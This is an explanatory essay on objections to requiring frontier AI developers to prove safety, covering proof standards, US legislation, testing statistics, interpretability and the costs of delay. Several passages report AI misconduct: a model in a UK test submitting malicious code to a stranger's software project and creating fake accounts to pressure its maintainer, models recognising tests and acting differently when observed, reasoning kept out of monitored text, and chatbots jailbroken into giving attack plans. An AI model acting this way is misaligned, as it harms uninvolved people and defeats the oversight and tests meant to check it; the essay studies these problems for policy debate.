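# Objections to Making AI Developers Prove Safety

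## What affirmative safety asks of AI developers

Affirmative safety is a proposal to require developers of high-risk artificial intelligence to present evidence, before they build or release a system, that its risks stay below an acceptable level. Under the usual rule for software, a company may release a product unless a regulator or an injured person shows that it is dangerous. The proposal mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. Its supporters fear that people will use these models to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that the systems themselves may escape human control. Critics reply that nobody can supply the evidence, and that waiting for it would do more harm than it prevents. They also argue that approval rules favor large firms and officials, and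 that developers who publish their models for anyone to download could not comply.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator name the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, meaning the highest probability of that harm it will accept. The developer would then have to show the regulator that its development and deployment practices keep the risk below that threshold, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper suggests thresholds of 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for large-scale misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation.

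They offered these numbers only as illustrations and did not specify a time period. This matters because if the threshold applied to each model separately, and developers released a hundred models in a year, all at the limit, the combined chance of a catastrophe in that year would be about 1 in 1,000.

Much of the argument relies on comparisons with other industries. Nuclear designers in the United States must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks Americans already face. For electronic safety systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission grades failures by frequency, from "frequent" (more likely than 1 in 1,000 a year) to "incredible" (below 1 in 10 million), and by consequence, from minor injuries to multiple deaths. Aircraft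 manufacturers must also prove that a new design is safe, and have it certified, before the aircraft may carry passengers.

Wasil and colleagues also took from these fields the principle that poor understanding of a system is itself a risk. They quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights, and Feynman objected to taking reassurance from the fact that those flights had returned safely. The erosion was not part of the design, he argued, so nobody could say how severe it would be on the next flight.

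A developer would normally present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Wasil and colleagues sorted the technical evidence into behavioural (what the model does under testing, including deliberate attempts to provoke it), cognitive (what goes on inside it) and developmental (how the developer trained it, ideally with mathematical guarantees). One test they proposed for cognitive evidence uses two models that give identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs, where one always follows instructions and the other does so only when it infers that someone is watching. The developer would have to tell them apart from their internals alone. They conceded that, as of 2024, research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Regulators could also ask about the developer's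 protection against theft of the model, its safety culture and its emergency plans.

These requirements differ sharply from the guidance that American companies already had. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, recommends halting development where catastrophic risks are present. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST left others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

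### Different standards, different stages

"Prove that it is safe" can mean several things, and critics often respond to one meaning with an argument against another. The most demanding reading is that a developer must prove its product will never harm anyone, a standard no car or kitchen knife could meet. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* interpreted the precautionary principle this way, though the principle is the view that a possibly harmful activity should wait until there is evidence that it is safe. A second standard, "reasonable assurance", comes from legal drafting and requires the developer to have good grounds for confidence that its precautions will prevent serious harm. Wasil and colleagues asked for risk below a stated threshold. They accept that some risk will remain, so pointing out that every technology can hurt somebody does not rebut their proposal.

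When a developer must prove safety matters as much as the standard of proof. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can offer only forecasts from earlier models and a description of its safeguards. A duty that begins before internal use covers a model that the developer is using but has not yet released, which matters if the danger lies in theft or in what the model does inside the company. At release, the developer has a finished model and the most evidence it will have before the public uses the model. Laws can also differ in who decides whether the developer has met the standard. A law can let developers certify their own compliance and punish them if they were wrong, or it can forbid release until a public authority agrees, which is called release approval, licensing or pre-approval.

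The opacity objection, that nobody can show a system is safe when nobody fully understands it, applies most strongly to numerical thresholds, especially before training. It applies less to reasonable assurance, because a court can judge whether a developer had sensible grounds without estimating the probability of disaster. The harm from delay is greatest under the no-harm standard, where the wait never ends, and is considerable under release approval, where the model is unavailable throughout review. People who fear regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, also have most reason to object to release approval, because self-certification gives officials much less to withhold. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it cannot recall the model, and any standard that counts what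 others later do with it becomes very hard to meet.

### How close the law has come

Legislators have tried several of these versions. A Hawaii bill, pending at the same time as California's better-known 2024 bill, would have created a state office to decide when and whether companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. Its drafters invoked the precautionary principle by name and wanted the state to "require affirmative proof of safety by artificial intelligence developers". It is less clear how much developers would have had to prove. In the passage that Reason reproduced, the drafters first asked innovators to show that an innovation "does not cause harm", then gave the purpose as preventing "potentially severe societal-scale risks and harms", which is much narrower.

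Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is the leading critic of such bills. He argues that the law should treat new algorithms as innocent until there is actual evidence of harm, a default he calls permissionless innovation. California's SB 1047 and the Hawaii bill placed the burden of proof quite differently, but Reason reported his criticism of SB 1047 alongside the Hawaii bill as if both presumed new technology guilty.

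SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes the bill's text as of May 2024, which gave a developer two ways to comply. It could certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might plausibly develop, certain hazardous capabilities, such as substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Otherwise it had to adopt a list of safeguards, including a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol that "provides reasonable assurance" against critical harms. It also had to refrain from training a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms.

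The developer had to make and sign a judgement about safety, but it did not need anyone's permission. If the state thought the judgement was wrong, the attorney general had to prove a breach, and a developer that had claimed the exemption wrongly, but reasonably and in good faith, was not in violation. Weil supported the bill but thought this was its main weakness, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a protocol gave too little assurance when nobody had yet thought of a better one. He wanted developers to pay for any harm their systems caused, whether or not they had been careless.

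In August 2024 California's legislators weakened the standard further, replacing "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". The amended bill would have judged a developer's conduct rather than the result, so a company that took every sensible precaution would have complied even if it could not show that its model was safe. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The law that California adopted later is mainly a disclosure law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. They do not have to show that the risk is below any particular level.

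On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening section, he credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to decide which models would count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the framework might give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. On paper, no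 developer had to prove anything. The order expressly creates no licensing scheme, and the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, as a writer at the legal forum Just Security pointed out.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export-control law. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order shut both models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

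The restrictions then eased unevenly. On June 26 Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, puts their number at more than 100. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted entities. At the end of June the general public still had neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. By December both companies had publicly released successor models.

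Dean Ball, a policy writer who wants government to oversee AI companies through private auditors instead of approving each model, had predicted something similar when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the result a de facto and involuntary licensing regime. According to thezvi's summary of the essay, Ball expected the White House to refuse approval by default until it had rules. If so, the burden of proof had moved to developers, but without the threshold that Wasil and colleagues had also proposed, which developers could know in advance and try to meet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was best placed to assess the evidence, but Ball noted that it was under a stop-work order for most of the episode.

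The promised framework did not settle the matter. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, and the Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) said the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

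Congress has since begun to draft legislation for what the executive branch had been improvising. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argued for something close to affirmative safety, saying that companies building the most powerful systems should be able "to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

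According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test the models before internal use and again before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. The burden is therefore shared. The developer must meet the standard, but the government does the testing, and the Commerce Secretary can stop a release only after concluding that the model seems unacceptably dangerous.

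Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act goes further than the SAFE AI Act in one respect. Developers would need approval to release an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator had not decided. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. They consider its timetable its biggest problem, because the Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

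## Can the safety of an opaque AI system be shown?

Engineers create a neural network by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing the rules it follows. Nobody can work out from those numbers what the finished model will do in every new situation. Critics of affirmative safety therefore argue that frontier models are a poor fit for a duty to prove safety. Such a duty makes sense, they say, when people already know that some designs are safe and the law only has to make manufacturers use them. Nobody knows this about frontier models or can say what a proof of safety for one would look like. The critics conclude that enforcing the duty as written would ban AI development, whatever its supporters intended.

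Critics expect loose enforcement to work little better. A developer might file thousands of pages to satisfy a government office, which only large companies could afford. Or it might prove something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that its model never prints a racial slur. Developers themselves accept part of the critics' premise that the safety of an opaque system cannot be shown. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", as quoted in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

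### What testing can establish

A developer would first run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of queries. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

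To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tests. Automated tests on that scale are feasible when a computer can judge the answers, but the result may not reassure anyone, because a service that handles a billion queries a day and fails once in a million would still fail 1,000 times a day.

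Catastrophe thresholds are far harder to meet with an operating record alone. Wasil and colleagues suggested a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. If that figure covered one year of a model's operation, a developer with no other evidence would need a record of about 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

Software engineers faced this problem long before large language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours on one machine would take about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued the same year that a long record without failures justifies surprisingly little confidence. If that record is the only evidence, the system has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

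### Tests that models recognise

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well in tests but badly in real use, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal this.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating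 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs.

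By the rule of three, 300 runs without an attack put the attack rate of Opus 5.5 below about 1%. But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, each repeated three times. If repetitions of a scenario tend to end alike, the evidence is closer to that from 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is closer to 3%.

A bigger problem is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

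Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the instructions of the exercise.

A developer also cannot rely on asking the model how it would behave. AISI's researchers replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it continued attacking in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

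In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figure rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with high autonomy, where accurate results matter most.

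A model may behave better under observation for innocent reasons, as people do. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusually good at spotting tests, and that Anthropic's researchers concluded its better behaviour under observation was not malicious. Even so, a safety case needs evidence of what the model does when it believes nobody is watching.

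### Reading the network

If a model's behaviour under test is unreliable evidence, a developer could look inside the model for the causes of that behaviour, as interpretability research aims to do. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

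The need for such tools is growing because the written reasoning that developers monitor is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe an internal state in words, and a second learns to rebuild the state from that description. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the state. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool exposed cases in which the model's internal activity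 reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

But the method rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful description, so a translation can mislead. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Researchers can also train a detector for one kind of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. This works because the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a safety case must also cover misconduct that nobody has anticipated.

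Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the opacity objection will weaken with time. But a regulator would want evidence that no combination of neurons will ever produce a dangerous plan, and knowing what most neurons respond to does not establish that.

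### The same model in different hands

Even fully understanding a model would not show how people will use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is advertising a product or tricking someone into revealing a password. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless, but if it accepts them it will sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences outside the model, such as the email filters that already catch fraudulent messages.

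The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* likewise finds that even well-executed model evaluations are insufficient, and suggests that regulators consider intervening in data, applications and policies as well as models. In the AISI incident, for example, the researchers tested Mythos 5 without safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products, so a high attack rate in the test does not establish the rate in those products.

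The argument is strongest for misuse, where a person supplies the harmful purpose. It is weaker for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer. The safeguards and setting affected how much damage it could do, but the tendency to attack came from the model.

### What a safety case can rest on

Wasil and colleagues asked for risk below a threshold, not certainty, so the duty they propose is not a ban by definition. Meeting it would still be difficult in practice, because developers would need evidence that the risk is below a number like 1 in 100,000.

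Other industries do not reach such numbers by testing whole systems either. Nuclear engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculate how often enough of them would fail together to damage the core. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, but they can build an argument from several kinds of evidence. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote the affirmative safety proposal, also wrote *Safety Cases* (2024) with colleagues. The paper distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, and that it would not cause one even if it could. It adds a fourth for the future, in which developers defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

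The most developed safety arguments are arguments from inability, which hold that a model can't cause the harm in question. A developer tests whether the model has a dangerous skill, and if it clearly lacks the skill, how it tends to behave hardly matters. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. The policies METR first studied in 2024 all tied precautions to thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

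In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons, though it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous either. It released the model with stronger protection against theft and with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The company had in effect accepted the burden of proof and failed to meet it, and this led to safeguards instead of a ban. However, Anthropic wrote that rule for itself, and a regulator might have been stricter.

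*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later tested the same danger directly. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

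This is better evidence than a written quiz, but it bounds the effect only loosely. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The study also tested novices using models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results appeared.

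When a model may have the skill, the developer has to rely on safeguards. Layering them can, in principle, make the chance of a missed attack very small. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss only one in a million, and about 3,000 tests of each without a miss would support the claim. The weak point is the assumption that they fail independently. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, ran a million tests, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI safeguards may also miss the same attacks, particularly if one model supervises another that had similar training.

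Attackers also do not choose their queries at random, so the rule of three does not apply to them. Developers instead measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past the company's biological-weapons classifiers. In October 2026 Anthropic judged that it had met its goal of having the system match or exceed all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. That makes undiscovered holes less likely but does not show how many remain.

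Outside this heavily defended area, safeguards look weaker. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers and got workable plans for a bombing and a power grid attack from each of four leading chatbots in under 12 hours.

The hardest case to make is that a capable model will not misbehave. Tests of this are "still nascent", according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. Anthropic nonetheless tried to make this case for Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which sets out specific ways the model could cause harm, then considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and capabilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down.

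A document like this lets outsiders find the weak steps in its argument. One is the reliance on experience with earlier models, which is open to the objection Feynman made to treating the shuttle's safe returns as evidence about the next flight. Within four months, a newer model in the same family had attacked a stranger's software project.

### Auditing the developer instead

Some of the sceptics conclude that regulators should examine how a company works and how its models behave in use, and rely less on judging models before release. There is a precedent in aviation, where regulators require developers of flight software to follow stricter procedures the more serious a failure would be. They do not require a measured failure rate, which Butler and Finelli thought nobody could supply. But under those procedures developers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and a neural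 network has no such code to trace.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Ion Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several AI companies, argues that no test before release can anticipate every task, tool and setting, and that some of the tools will not exist yet. He would keep testing as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world. Obligations would grow with a system's autonomy and impact, and companies that reported and fixed problems in good faith would receive legal protection.

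Continuous assessment suits frequent, reversible harms, where the regulator can learn from each incident, much better than it suits a pandemic or the theft of a model, where the first incident may be the catastrophe. It also depends on noticing misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

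Others would start earlier, during development. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that the law should require companies to manage their own risks. Ball's plan to regulate companies instead of models is similar.

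Auditors cannot yet do this work to a high standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that no reliable mechanism exists for confirming whether frontier companies' safety claims are accurate. They recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect them. Auditors who see a company's code and logs can give better assurance but create another route for theft, and in-house auditors reduce that risk but are somewhat less independent, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out.

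An audit can show that a company did what it promised, which is enough for a law that requires reasonable care. But it cannot establish the probability of a disaster from the company's good conduct. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining tests with evidence of good engineering practice raised the reliability one could demonstrate, but not to the levels that the most critical systems needed.

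### Which risks developers can bound

Developers can measure how often common, visible errors occur. A company that checks 3,000 random answers from live use and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, and it can repeat the check every week. With a trial lasting months, it can roughly bound how much a model helps novices, though only for the models and tasks tested. It can also report how much effort skilled attackers put into trying to get past its safeguards without success.

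Nobody can do the same for a rare, severe act by an autonomous model, or for loss of control over AI systems. The evidence on these risks depends on behaviour that models may change when they suspect a test, and on internal processes that researchers can only partly interpret. It is also hard to measure how much a model helps expert weapon-makers, because there are few of them and they do not volunteer for trials. If a developer gave a regulator a figure of 1 in 100,000 for any of these risks, the figure would be an opinion.

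Critics take the opacity of AI systems as a reason to drop the duty to prove safety. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that the behaviour of today's models emerges unpredictably from training, so they want governments to contain the risks, with measures that would probably include licensing, while supporting research into designs that people can prove safe. Few people would open a bridge to traffic if its builder could not estimate the load it would bear, even if nobody had proved that it would collapse.

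The comparison assumes that the danger is substantial. Engineers know that overloaded bridges fall, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe on the scale that these thresholds address. A critic who wants to proceed therefore needs some reason to think the risk is low, and cannot take it from tests that the critic has called uninformative. A supporter who wants to wait has to explain what evidence would justify proceeding, and why waiting is worth the lost benefits.

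## Innovation costs, competition and regulatory capture

Adam Thierer would object to affirmative safety even if developers could supply the evidence, because he thinks delay itself does harm. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022), he starts from harms that nobody sees. When a regulator approves a product that injures people, the victims can complain, but when it blocks a product that would have helped people, they never find out what they missed. A rule that presumes new technology is dangerous therefore seems less harmful than it is, especially when nobody has yet thought of the technology's best uses.

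He also argues that engineers learn safety mainly by trial and error. Most algorithm failures are mundane and hard to foresee, so a regulator who tries to list them in advance will restrict some harmless products and still miss some real dangers. Dean Ball made a similar point about Claude Fable 5 in his June 2026 essay. He thought some of Anthropic's restrictions on the model were too tight, but expected public use would have taught the company how to loosen them safely.

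Thierer wants AI companies to be subject to the law. If a product hurts someone, the victim can sue, and agencies can order recalls or enforce consumer-protection rules. He generally prefers these remedies because they respond to harm that has already happened.

But trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) favours learning from experience with lighter rules, but warns that the most severe harms might create conditions that are hard to escape. Lawsuits also work poorly for the most severe harms. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $10 trillion in damages, so it has little financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion.

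In his essay, Thierer accepts strict precaution where harm would be irreversible or catastrophic, and he includes autonomous weapons in that group. He says that the vast majority of AI is different, and that anyone who wants precaution must justify it with an analysis that counts the lost benefits. He wrote this six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a claim about most AI products is weak evidence about the few frontier models that affirmative safety would cover. Thierer and supporters of affirmative safety could agree on the exception and still disagree about whether those models fall under it.

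### What a delay has to prevent

Suppose, for illustration, that a review delays a model by three months, that each month of delay costs society $10 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay costs $30 billion, or 0.3% of the cost of a catastrophe, so the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points (about 1 in 330).

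Two people who agree on the costs of delay and disaster can still disagree about whether to wait for a review, because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who thinks that an unreviewed release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that a review would cut that chance by a quarter, should wait, because the reduction of 0.5 percentage points is worth $50 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should release the model, because even a perfect review would save only $10 billion on average.

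On the same assumptions, a model that meets Wasil and colleagues' suggested risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 carries an expected loss of $100 million. Delaying it for three months to remove the remaining risk would cost 300 times what it saved. A supporter can answer that the review is meant to find out whether the model is anywhere near the threshold.

If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, a reduction of 0.003 points would justify the delay. A review that ran alongside the last months of training would delay the release less, so a smaller reduction would justify it. The reduction must also be net of any risk the delay adds. Ball argues that people can use frontier models for defence only if they have access to them, so a delay that leaves software flaws unpatched adds some risk.

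Ball also points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them revenue. Some of that loss is not a loss to society, because customers can keep using an older model or buy a rival's.

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to within 0.3 points, so whoever bears the burden of proof is likely to lose, whatever the true risk.

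### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. Companies introduced about 43 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict what would have happened without the law, and attributed nearly all the decline to the law. He compared the net harm to consumers to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs.

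A comparison over time in one country cannot rule out other causes. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline. Drug companies had been required to show safety since 1938, so Peltzman measured the cost of adding a requirement to prove effectiveness. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market under the older safety rule.

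Medical devices offer a better comparison, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. It puts the riskiest devices in Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually show that a product is equivalent to an existing one, and makers of Class I devices generally just register. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types the FDA moved down a class with similar types it left alone.

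For the 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of firms entering the market for the first time rose by 600%, from one a decade for a typical device type to about seven. Hospitalisations linked to these devices may have risen, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

For device types that moved from Class II to Class I, the price of procedures using them fell by 32% and reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%, compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change. Rogers attributes the safety gain to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers some legal protection, and losing that protection gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Larger firms, which had more to lose in court, improved most.

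This is good evidence for Thierer's view that approval suppresses innovation and that liability can replace approval, at least for products such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing. It is much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Rogers estimates that moving a device type down from Class III makes it less safe unless the type is at least about 30 years old, by which time engineers know how it fails. For moves down from Class II, the threshold is 63 years. ChatGPT is four years old, and developers replace their leading models within months.

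The safety results may also be less reliable than they look. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution noted that the FDA's injury database only began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, not long before many of the moves to Class I, so changes in reporting could distort the comparison. He was discussing an earlier draft, and the 2025 version also measures serious injuries as a share of all reports, which partly reduces this problem. Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to devices the FDA had chosen to keep in that class.

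Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an FDA for AI could work. A drug is one molecule that stays the same after approval, and regulators know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has established tests and known probabilities. But developers and customers keep modifying AI models, and nobody has a comparable list of harms. An AI model that its developer decided not to release can also cause harm if someone steals it, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf. They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the two most serious problems.

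An AI regulator could work towards an approval system by starting with reporting duties and learning what to test. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove drugs already on sale, and took more than half a century to reach its modern system. But a regulator that allows products on sale before the research is finished has to make companies finish it afterwards. When researchers checked five years later, drug companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study drugs approved in 2008.

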